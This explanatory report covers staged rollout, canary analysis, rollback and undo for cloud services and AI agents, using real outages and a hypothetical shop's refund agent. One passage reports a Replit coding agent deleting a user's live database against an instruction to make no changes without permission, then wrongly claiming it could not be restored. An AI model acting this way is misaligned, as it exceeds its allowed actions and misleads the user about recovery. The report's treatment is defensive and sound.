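The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 differs from the other four because no release caused it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a timing fault in the Northern Virginia region. AWS ran three copies of a program in three separate zones for resilience, but all three updated the same record, which other systems use to find the database DynamoDB. One copy fell far behind and overwrote the current record with an old plan. Another copy then deleted that plan during cleanup, which left the record empty.

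Other systems couldn't find the database for nearly three hours, and the knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon. The damage mostly stayed within the region, and customers who kept copies of their tables elsewhere could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, customers of the data service Redshift in every region couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which shares out traffic between machines, can remove when health checks fail.

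### Did staging fail?

In most of these cases, the operators had bypassed staged rollout, by design or by accident. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare routinely sent their files everywhere at once, and Microsoft's checks failed to stop its change. Google's case is more awkward for progressive delivery because the code passed every stage only because nothing was using the faulty part. A longer bake time would not have helped. AWS's rule about a minimum number of requests comes closer to a remedy, provided that the team counts uses of the new code and not just requests to the service. Google's own remedy, a flag, would have let engineers turn on the new check in one region at a time and see it run.

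These outages are also a skewed sample, because operators rarely publish a postmortem when a canary stops a bad version. By Microsoft's own count, Gandalf, the system that monitors Azure's rollouts, caught 155 critical failures early over eight months. We therefore can't estimate from five famous failures how often staging works. They are better evidence that staging tends to be missing for data and configuration that somebody wants everywhere immediately.

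Companies rush these updates because attackers and bots change their methods, and because a customer's quota should be the same in every region. But CrowdStrike's customers would have lost very little protection if the company had first tried its update on a few machines for ten minutes, and the bad file stayed live for 78 minutes anyway.

A written policy is not enough either. AWS and Microsoft had both said by 2020 that they released configuration in the same sort of stages as code, yet Microsoft's Azure Front Door still failed in 2025. An operator has to find every route by which a change can reach production, including policy tables and program-generated files, and then test whether each one blocks a harmless but invalid change.

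### What a cell is for an agent

Running 20 copies of the shop's complaints agent does little to contain a bad release if all 20 use one key to the same database. To make cells, the shop has to separate what each copy can access. AWS recommended three measures to NIST for critical software in general, and they also suit agents. They are to give each important workload its own partition, such as a separate cloud account, to give each software component its own identity, and to refuse any access that nobody has explicitly authorised.

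Suppose the shop divides its customers into 20 cells, each with about 500 complaints a day. Each cell has its own payment account, and its agent has a credential that opens only the records of that cell's customers. An agent that starts deleting records can harm at most 5% of customers, whereas with a shared database it could harm all of them. The shop releases a new agent version to one cell first, while the others keep the old one.

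The shop can also cap each cell's daily spending on refunds. If a fifth of complaints end in a refund and the average refund is £30, a cell pays out £3,000 on a normal day, so the shop might set the cap at £4,000. A faulty agent can then lose no more than that each day, and the other 19 cells carry on. A single cap of £80,000 for the whole shop would allow the same total spending, but one faulty agent could use it all and leave every other customer without a refund.

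The cap limits the loss but leaves little time to react. At £50 a refund, an agent that pays one customer every second reaches £4,000 in 80 seconds. If the shop's tool gateway allows only one refund every five minutes, still about three times the normal rate, the same loss takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, by which time somebody may well have noticed.

If the spending cap breaks, the system should refuse every refund, because the shop may never recover money paid to a dishonest customer, and honest customers can still get their refunds the next day. After its outage, Google chose the opposite for its cloud quota checks and decided to let requests through when a check breaks. That makes sense for quotas, where a wrong refusal can take a customer's business offline.

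The other habit is retrying a failed request elsewhere. Shuffle sharding depends on this, and it does no harm when looking up a web address, but it can pay a refund twice. If the first payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost, the agent may retry in another cell, which has no record of that payment and pays again. To prevent this, the shop should keep each customer in exactly one cell, or give every refund a unique reference that the payment company will accept only once.

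The cells still share some things. If all 20 agents send email from the same domain and one of them starts sending junk, mail providers may block email from the whole shop. A mistyped cap copied to every cell at once can do as much damage as Google's blank policy fields, so changes to the caps also need to go out cell by cell. The cells probably all call the same model too, so a model failure can affect all of them at once.

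## How does canary analysis decide that a new version is worse?

Canary analysis is the usual way to look for faults before a release moves to its next step. Software compares the same measurements from the canary and the control, and the release then advances, waits for a person to investigate, or rolls back.

### Choosing a control

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends using a fresh copy of the old version as the control, started at the same time as the canary and given the same number of machines and the same amount of traffic. Most of the machines already in production have been running for days and have filled their caches (stores of recent results that save repeating work). A canary starts with empty caches and may be slower than those machines for that reason alone.

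CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, works this way. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, give the example of a service with three machines. The company adds two more, one running the old version and one, the canary, running the new version. The canary then gets a fifth of the traffic, which is a lot. CloudKitchens later set the canary's share directly, so that it no longer depended on the number of machines.

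Google warns that the before-and-after comparison that blue-green deployment requires is risky. If a payment company slows down just after the release, the slowdown will look like the new version's fault. When a control group runs the old version at the same time, both groups slow down and the difference between them stays about the same.

Machine-learning models add a difficulty that a simultaneous control doesn't remove. The 2026 paper *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that when a model is replaced because its input data has shifted, the new model may go through its canary while the data is still shifting. The shift may also have corrupted the new model.

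Google also advises running only one canary at a time. Suppose a team tries a new checkout page on some machines and a new database driver on others. If the driver is faulty and some of the machines running it serve as the control for the checkout page, the control will perform badly, and the team may miss a fault in the checkout page. If some machines have both changes, the team can't tell which one caused the errors on those machines.

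### Choosing the metrics

Google's engineers rank metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and recommend using only the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, the best metrics are usually the share of requests that fail and the response time. Processor use is a poorer choice because it can rise without affecting users.

Even error counts can mislead. A "page not found" error may mean that the new version has lost a page, or only that somebody has shared a broken link. Google suggests leaving such errors out of the comparison and having a separate program request a known page at regular intervals. Error counts can also mislead when the measurement period is longer than the canary. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the metric is errors per hour, the figure includes errors from before the canary began.

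Some faults make a canary look healthier than it is. Dauginis and Chen describe changes to a data format that only the canary could read, so the canary had fewer errors than the control while the service as a whole was failing. A deleted function is also hard to catch, because the canary produces no measurements of it to compare. CloudKitchens now also follows whole orders from one service to the next. This still doesn't catch wrong answers that raise no error, which are a bigger problem for AI agents than for most software.

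### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the old version fails 0.1% of requests and the new one fails 0.2%. The number of requests a team needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, n comes to about 23,500.

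The web service with 3 million requests in four weeks sends about 223 an hour to a 5% canary. If the old version fails 0.1% of requests and the control is the same size as the canary, the wait depends heavily on how bad the new version is:

| New version's failure rate | Requests per group | Time for a 5% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 4.4 days |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 13 hours |
| 1% | 1,060 | just under 5 hours |
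| 20% | about 30 | 9 minutes |

A canary that runs for a few hours will therefore catch a badly broken version but will usually miss one that doubles a low failure rate. Using all the remaining traffic as the control helps a little, since the canary then needs about 16,100 requests, or three days, to detect the doubling. But the team is then comparing fresh machines with old ones again. The formula also treats requests as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence if one customer's broken account causes most of the failures.

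Google releases new versions in stages. The first canary is very small, and the team checks it only for obvious problems such as crashes and failed requests. Later canaries are larger, so the team can use subtler metrics.

The hypothetical shop's complaints agent has the same problem. At 5% reach, the new version handles 500 complaints a day. If it misjudges 2% of complaints and the old one misjudges 1%, the shop needs about 2,300 complaints in each group to detect the difference, which takes nearly five days. Somebody also has to work out which complaints the agent misjudged.

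### Kayenta and the combined score

Kayenta is a canary analysis tool that works inside Spinnaker. Google and Netflix developed it jointly from Netflix's internal system, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*. It collects each metric as a series of readings, such as the average response time in each minute, and compares the two groups with a Mann-Whitney U test.

The test pairs every canary reading with every control reading and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the versions behave alike, that should happen in about half the pairs. For example, if the canary's response times are 12, 15 and 18 milliseconds and the control's are 10, 11 and 14, the canary is slower in 8 of the 9 pairs. But with only three readings each, chance alone would make the canary slower in at least 8 pairs one time in ten. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings per metric. The test uses only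 the order of the readings, so one extreme value can't decide the result.

By default, Kayenta flags a metric only when a 98% confidence interval for the difference between the canary and the baseline lies wholly outside a margin around zero. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes a canary that passes despite being 23% slower, when the team allows 20%, because the readings vary too much to establish a real difference. A pass therefore means Kayenta found no clear evidence of harm, and noisy metrics pass more easily.

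Kayenta then combines the results into a score out of 100. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the total is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker suggests starting with three one-hour runs, failing the canary immediately if any run scores below 75 and passing it only if the last run scores at least 95.

With 20 metrics in one group, one can fail and the canary still scores 95. With a dozen, one failure brings the score down to 92, so all twelve have to pass. If each had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly good version would fail

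1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22, or 22% of the time.

The real figure is probably lower, because Kayenta ignores small differences and metrics tend to be correlated. Even so, each extra metric raises the chance of rejecting a good version.

An average can also hide a serious fault, so a team can mark a metric as critical. If that metric gets significantly worse and passes a set limit, the score drops to zero. By default, Kayenta leaves out any metric with no readings and fails the canary only if at least half of all metrics are missing, so a version that breaks its own error reporting could still pass on its other metrics. To prevent this, the team can require data for the metrics it relies on.

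For the 5% canary above, 50 one-minute readings cover fewer than 200 requests, far fewer than the 23,500 needed to detect a doubling. CloudKitchens started with the Mann-Whitney test and later added Fisher's exact test, which works directly with counts of successes and failures and suits small samples better. If 5 of 50 canary requests fail and none of 50 control requests do, Fisher's test calculates the probability that five failures scattered at random over the 100 requests would all land in the canary, which is 2.8%.

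### Checking too often

The Mann-Whitney test, like most standard tests, keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if a team runs it once per canary. A team that wants to catch a fault early will want to run it every few minutes. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix's developers ran Kayenta's tests several times during a canary to try to spot faults sooner.

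Each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm, because random variation can look like a fault at any check and the team stops at the first alarm. If one check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two checks have a chance closer to 10%, as Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries that were identical to their controls and tested each one after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, Mann-Whitney and Kolmogorov-Smirnov, raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the canaries, while their own sequential test raised none.

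A sequential test allows for repeated checks by demanding stronger evidence at each one. Netflix's version estimates what share of videos start within any given time, and puts a margin of error around that share. For one group, the ordinary and sequential margins are

ordinary: √[ln(2/α) / 2n]

sequential: 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

where n is the number of observations, α is the accepted chance of error, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. With 1,000 observations and α at 5%, the ordinary margin is 4.3 percentage points and the sequential one 8.7. The wider margin has a 95% chance of holding at every check, however many there are. Netflix divides α between the two groups and raises an alarm when their margins stop overlapping for any starting time.

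The method compares whole distributions because an average can hide harm. A new version could leave the average starting time unchanged while a few viewers with slow connections wait much longer, and those viewers are the most likely to give up.

The sequential margin needs about 4,100 observations to shrink to the size that the ordinary one reaches at 1,000. Netflix has plenty of viewers, so this hardly matters there. In one canary, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices, and in another it took 65 seconds to detect slower starts. Lindon and colleagues say the old approach would have taken 30 minutes or more.

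A service with less traffic may do better with a group sequential test, which spreads the permitted false-alarm rate over a limited number of checks. Spotify simulated experiments with 500 users in each group, 14 checks and a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Group sequential tests detected the difference 90% to 93% of the time when the planned sample size was correct, compared with 67% to 72% for tests that allow unlimited checking. But a group sequential test needs a good estimate of the final sample size. When Spotify's simulated experiments ran past the planned size, false alarms rose from 5% to about 7%. A group sequential test still seems reasonable for a canary with three hourly checks and predictable traffic.

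### Google's Canary Analysis Service

Google's Canary Analysis Service returns a verdict of pass or fail. The release tool specifies which machines are the canary, which are the control, and what period to compare. The service then fetches the metrics and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. If any check fails, the release fails. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) explain in *Canary Analysis Service* that Google left out a confidence score because each release tool would have needed its own rule for acting on it.

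By 2018 the service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day, using at least five minutes of data for each. These changes included updates to configuration and data, which CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were still sending everywhere at once years later. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes how Netflix now does something similar for the data behind its catalogue, testing it with production traffic and detecting problems in under ten minutes.

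Google's canary service can run default checks, so teams don't each have to choose their own statistical settings. It compares the results with those from earlier releases of the same program and ignores a check that usually fails. This cuts false alarms, but an engineer who assumes that an alarm is false may keep retrying a bad release until the failure becomes usual and the service ignores it too.

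The automatic checks are also purely relative. Errors could triple from one per million requests to three, and few users would notice. If the canary damages a database that it shares with the control, both groups get worse and the difference between them may stay small. Google's workbook therefore recommends also checking absolute limits, such as the service's SLO.

Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem. They also report noticeably more postmortems among groups that don't use it, though those groups may differ in other ways. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Both estimates come from operators and concern outages that never happened. Google's team found the service's value so hard to measure that it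 studied large outages the service had failed to prevent instead.

### Gandalf and hundreds of rollouts at once

Microsoft can't follow the advice to run one canary at a time, because Azure has more than 300 rollouts a day and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) receive several in one day. When faults increase, Microsoft has to work out which rollout, if any, caused them. Li and colleagues describe how its Gandalf system does this by correlating faults with rollouts across the whole cloud.

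Gandalf first uses the past 30 days of data to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then checks which updates were installed on each affected machine. Each fault counts as a vote for blaming the updates that arrived before it and a veto against blaming those that arrived only afterwards, because a fault that was already there points to some other cause. Faults soon after an update count for more than later ones.

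Gandalf also checks which machines have the fault. It rules out an update if fewer than 80% of those machines received it during the period in question. Suppose 100 machines develop the same fault, and 90 of them had just received a network update and 40 a storage update. Gandalf rules out the storage update but keeps the network update as a possible cause. Finally, it estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects, and decides whether to stop the rollout.

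Gandalf runs two analyses side by side. The fast one covers the hour before and the hour after each update on each machine, and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slow one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Microsoft needs both. The fast analysis would have missed the Azure fault that surfaced more than 32 hours after deployment, because the fault never caused a spike and affected only a few machines at a time. In another case, an installation script didn't cover one hardware model, and machines crashed one to three days after a network update. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update while the rollout was still in its canary regions.

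Correlation is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomly chosen control, and Gandalf sometimes attributes a failure to the wrong update. One faulty update deleted a folder without any immediate effect. When a customer later updated an operating system that needed the folder, Gandalf attributed the resulting failure to the operating system.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 92.4% precision and 100% recall for updates to the machines that host customers' work, where it caught the 155 critical failures. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Recall normally means the share of all bad rollouts that a system catches, but here 100% means that no bad rollout caused an outage in Microsoft's most serious categories. Gandalf could have missed smaller faults without lowering that figure.

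The results for Azure's management services need a similar correction. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The paper gives 99.8%, which matches two misses out of roughly 1,200 deployments. That is still a good record, but recall normally counts only the deployments with real problems, and most of the 1,200 were healthy.

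### Alarms that engineers ignore

An accurate alarm doesn't prevent a bad release if the team overrides it. When Gandalf stopped an update to one Azure service in the canary regions, the team was sure that another component had caused the faults and asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and this time the team investigated and found that its own update was at fault. Google has also had incidents in which users ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

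Frequent false alarms make this more likely. In *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) trace many of Meta's false alarms to overly tight thresholds, canaries too small for the metric, and problems in other teams' services. Meta lets engineers skip a check on canaries that are too small for it, and replay a proposed check against 30 days of past measurements to see which incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Most teams never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults did more good than helping individual teams write better checks.

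Over one year, Meta's false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only about half a percentage point too low. However, a low false positive rate doesn't show how many faults the checks miss, since a check that never flags anything also has no false positives.

CloudKitchens at first only records the result of a new check. If the check proves reliable, it can alert an engineer, and only a well-proven check can trigger a rollback by itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases grew by 28%. Davidovich and Chamley suggest testing the analysis before trusting it, by confirming that it passes a canary identical to the control and fails a version with a planted fault.

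### What a clean canary rules out

Suppose the shop's new agent handles 5,000 complaints, which takes ten days at 5% reach, and does nothing harmful. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If p is the chance of harm in each task, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 independent tasks is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

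p ≈ 3 / 5,000 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation. At a rate of 0.06%, the agent would take six harmful actions a day if it handled all of the shop's 10,000 daily complaints, and 60 a day at a business with 100,000 daily tasks.

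The calculation assumes that the canary's customers resemble the shop's other customers and that the staff would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects when a study reports none. If the staff would notice only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to 0.12%.

The shop would need 300,000 tasks without a harmful action to bring the limit down to one in 100,000. At 500 complaints a day, that would take 600 days. No practical canary can rule out harms this rare, so for the worst of them the shop has to rely on safeguards such as the refund cap, which work even if nobody has detected a fault.

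## What can automatic rollback undo?

When a new version fails its canary analysis, a release tool can start the rollback without waiting for a person. Rolling back stops the new version from doing more harm. If the operator kept a copy of the data from before it was damaged, they can usually restore it, but no rollback can take back an email or a payment that has already been sent.

### From alarm to restored version

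An automatic rollback begins with a trigger, such as a canary whose error rate is well above the control's. The release tool stops sending the new version to more machines, then moves traffic back to the old one. In a canary or blue-green release, the old version is still available, so redirecting traffic is enough. AWS describes the blue-green switch back as nearly instantaneous. If the new version has already replaced the old one everywhere, the tool has to reinstall the old one. It should do this a few machines at a time, because restarting too many at once can overload a shared database, as Google found in June 2025.

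The tool then has to check that every server is running the old version and that the error rate is back to normal. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* describes engineers who can't see whether a service has restarted, so they don't know whether it still needs a rollback or has already had one. AWS also advises teams to consider rolling back other environments that could have the same problem, even if customers there haven't noticed it yet.

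Reinstalling the old version doesn't always return the system to its earlier state. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on Amazon's database DynamoDB, whose engineers learned that tests often leave out the rollback procedure. Before each deployment, they now install the new version in a test, roll it back and check that the system still works.

### When old code meets new data

A rollback can fail because the new version has changed data that the old version needs. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle is a change of protocol, the format in which programs store or exchange data. Suppose a new version starts compressing files before it saves them. The old version doesn't decompress files, so after a rollback it can't read anything the new version saved. Changing a single number can also make versions incompatible. If servers signal to each other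 every five seconds and a new version changes the interval to ten, servers on the old version treat the updated ones as down and disconnect.

AWS splits such a change into two releases. To switch from the XML file format to JSON, AWS first releases a version that can read both but still writes XML. The next release starts writing JSON. A team can safely roll back the second release, but it can't then roll back the first as well, because the original version can't read JSON. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the two, and checks that every server has the first before it starts the second.

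The same approach works for renaming a database column. Suppose the hypothetical shop stores customers' phone numbers in a column called "phone" and wants to call it "mobile". If it renames the column in one step, every server on the old version starts failing, because it asks for a column that no longer exists. The shop can avoid this by keeping both columns for a while:

| Stage | Code reads | Code writes | Oldest version the shop can safely return to |
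|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | phone | phone | 1 |
| Version 2, after adding an empty "mobile" column | phone | both | 1 |
| Version 3, after copying the old numbers across | mobile | both | 1 |
| Version 4 | mobile | mobile | 3 |
| Version 4, after deleting the "phone" column | mobile | mobile | 4 |

The shop should start copying only when every server runs version 2, because a server on version 1 would save new numbers only in the old column. If the shop returns to version 1, it has to repeat the copying before it tries again.

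Version 4 is the first that limits how far back the shop can go. A customer who changes numbers under version 4 still has the old number in the "phone" column. Version 2 would read that number and ring the wrong person, without any error message. The shop should run version 3 until it is confident it won't need version 2 again.

AWS tests such changes by upgrading about half of a test fleet, then the rest, and then rolling everything back. In one earlier test environment, each service had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. A change passed its tests there and then caused errors in production.

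The essay *You can't have a rollback button* argues that a running web application has no versions to return to, only a current state that includes its databases, and that "the rollback button is a lie". That seems too strong, since AWS's method makes many rollbacks safe, but this safety depends on work that engineers have to do before the release.

### Restoring deleted data

If a new version has deleted or corrupted data, the operator needs a snapshot, which is a copy of the data at one moment. Restoring it also discards every correct change made since. If the shop restores its 9 a.m. snapshot at 1 p.m., it loses four hours of orders unless it has a separate record of them.

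In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Lemkin, who was building an application with the agent and posted about it on X, had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent wrote that a rollback could not restore them, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically.

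Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's input, so nothing enforced it. The agent's statement about the rollback was also wrong, and a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. An operator should test its backups to find out what it can restore, and keep them where the agent's credentials can't delete them.

### Restoring the whole agent

To roll back an agent, the operator has to restore its model, prompt, tools, memory and rules together, which requires a record of the exact version of each. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, says a team must also record the data and the computing environment to reproduce an AI system's earlier behaviour.

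Restoring an agent's old model and prompt doesn't restore its memory, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a faulty version of the shop's agent saves a note that customers don't need to send photos of broken lamps. The shop restores the old model and prompt, but the old agent reads the note and keeps approving refunds without photos. If the shop restores the memory from before the release, it removes the note but also loses anything useful the agent has learned since, such as a customer's new address.

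*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's entire long-term memory each time the agent adds to it, and can restore any snapshot. It doesn't try to undo effects outside the memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) covers more, restoring the agent's working context and its computing environment to the same checkpoint. It also keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can use it on the next try.

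Tools need the same care as the database column. If the new version came with a redesigned refund tool and the shop has removed the old one, a rollback will restore a prompt that refers to a missing tool. The shop should keep the old tool until it no longer needs any version that uses that tool. If the shop rents its model from another company, it also depends on that company to keep the old model available.

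### Forty wrong refunds

Rolling back the agent doesn't reverse the actions it has already taken. Operators can limit or repair the effects in a few ways, most of which need preparation.

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order as "refunded" is idempotent, but paying £30 is not. Attaching a unique reference, or key, to each refund makes the payment idempotent. The key should come from the order and the item, because an agent that generates a new key for each attempt can still pay twice.

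A compensating transaction is a new action, such as cancelling a hotel booking, that offsets an earlier one. In a saga, a method from 1987, each step of a long task has a compensating step. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares these steps when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. However, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can itself fail and may not reverse every consequence. *NaSh* (2025) adds that some services allow an action to be undone only within a time limit, and others cancel the action but keep the payment.

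With delayed commitment, software puts an action in a queue and carries it out later, provided that nobody has cancelled it.

Suppose a new version of the shop's agent issues 40 wrong refunds of £30 over four hours, one every six minutes, before an alarm fires at 1 p.m. The total is £1,200. In 32 cases the customer deserved nothing. In the other 8, the customer deserved one refund but got two, because the reply to the agent's first request went missing and the agent asked again. These 8 are spread evenly over the four hours. Each technique on its own would have done the following:

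| Technique | Effect on the 40 wrong refunds | Money saved or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the old agent version | Prevents a 41st, recovers none | £0 |
| Restoring the 9 a.m. database snapshot | Changes the shop's records, recovers none | £0 |
| Unique payment keys | Blocks the 8 duplicates | £240 |
| Holding each refund for one hour | Lets the shop cancel the last 10 | £300 |
| Asking customers to return the money | Depends on the customers | £400 if a third of the total comes back |

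Two of the last 10 refunds are duplicates, so the keys and the hold together stop 16 refunds and save £480. The shop can then ask the other 24 customers for the money. If a third of them pay it back, the shop recovers another £240 and loses £480 in all.

Restoring the snapshot could make things worse. The database would have no record of the refunds the shop has paid since 9 a.m., so if a customer complains again, the agent may pay a second time. The shop should keep the database as it is and add a correction to each of the 40 orders.

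The shop would have had to hold refunds for four hours, the time the alarm took to fire, to stop all 40. A subtle fault can take days to detect, and honest customers won't want to wait that long for £30. A long hold makes more sense for rare, expensive actions, such as refunds over £500. The hold should also cover emails about the refunds, or customers will read about a refund that the shop then cancels.

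The shop also has to separate the 40 wrong refunds from the correct ones, which is much easier if it has logged the agent version and the reason for every refund. The outcome of some payments may be unknown because no confirmation arrived. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends counting the budget for uncertain actions as spent during recovery, so the agent can't use it twice.

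### How undo systems perform in tests

In an early proposal, *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to check what an agent has done than what it is about to do. They therefore wanted to let the agent act and give its user a way to undo the result. For a web service, GoEX could use a language model to write the reverse command. They acknowledged that this gave no guarantee, and let developers supply a list of trusted reverse commands instead. For actions with no reverse, such as sending an email, GoEX restricted the agent's credentials. The paper presents a design but does not measure how often the undo works.

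Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested automatic rollback in STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS records each change and, if a repair makes the system worse, reverses the changes from last to first. It measures this with a severity score based on the number of alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. A repair may contain at most 20 commands. STRATUS blocks any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup folder instead of deleting it.

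With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Undo seems to have mattered a lot because, without it, each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt, though 13 problems is a small sample. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half, helped by a quirk of the simulation in which restarting a program could make the fault disappear. STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time, and the authors say that perfect undo remains difficult where outside systems are involved.

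Newer systems focus on holding actions back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole booking is ready to be finalized. If the flight fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

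The team tested Atomix on simulated shop tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, a deliberately extreme rate. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other debris, while most alternatives managed 0% to 7%. A simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the task completed 16, so Atomix had no clear advantage over it. But restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails it should have blocked and released all 500 valid ones. These results depend on someone correctly labelling each tool as reversible or irreversible.

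*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's outside actions until software has checked the task as a whole. This can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a log that contains a secret key, summarising the log and posting the summary to colleagues. Cordon stopped all 45 test workflows that would have broken a rule, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences. After releasing an action, Cordon can only help the operator audit or compensate for it.

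Such safeguards also need support from the services the agent uses. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks in which a service carried out a request but its confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 84% of trials under normal conditions, but only 47% when the confirmation went missing. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials. Adding unique keys lowered that figure only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services used the keys. Those three had no duplicates. The main experiment used two small open models, although the team found a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models.

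The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, does little to fill this gap. A tool can declare that repeating a call is safe, but *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that these declarations are optional and unenforced, and can't describe how to compensate for an action. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services, such as banks and email providers, accept an identifier for an agent's task and be able to reverse everything done under it. Each service would have to build this support itself.

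Few agent systems offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27, including systems that only restore memory. It found that reversing outside effects was rarer still. There is also little evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one study of agent applications in production, apart from agents that run cloud systems.

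### Rolling back a robot's skills

Two 2026 papers from overlapping teams apply canaries and rollback to embodied agents, which control robots. Both used simulated robot arms. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) released new versions of skills such as grasping and placing objects, then disturbed the simulation with sensor noise, slower motors and different object positions. Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of 240 attempts.

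The system also checks before each release whether a rollback would still work. The team calculated from recorded runs, without repeating the experiment, that the success rate would have been 58% without this check. In the paper's example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often and keeps each movement within the safety limits, but it skips an alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on.

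In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a canary crashes halfway. They caused an error 50 times in the program that collects the canary's measurements, and the system returned to the old version every time. Without the system's rollback guard, the new version stayed active in all 50 runs, even though the canary had ended. The software could detect and respond to this error, but it couldn't do so in a power failure.

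ICAN-DEPLOY also gives each robot a digital fingerprint based on its prompt, its policies and the names of its skills, but not their versions. The fingerprint stays the same during an upgrade, so the robot can keep its safety certificate. The paper acknowledges that a new version of the grasping skill could use more force without changing the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint therefore can't confirm that a rollback has worked, so the operator also has to check which version of each skill is running.

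## What do shadow mode and dry runs show before an agent acts?

Operators can't undo everything an agent does, so they try to find out what a new version would do before they let it act. In shadow mode, they run the new version on copies of live inputs and record its outputs without using them. In a dry run, a system lists or simulates the actions it would take without carrying them out. Either method can reveal a bad decision before it affects a customer. Both are much worse at showing what the agent would do next, because that depends on how people and other systems respond to its actions.

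### What is real in each method

Two related methods give the agent more feedback. Simulated tools return invented results when the agent calls them. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the real tools run only on test data.

| Method | Inputs | Tools | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Real or invented | Agent's actions listed, not carried out | None |
| Shadow mode | Copies of live inputs | Can read real data but not change it | None for customers |
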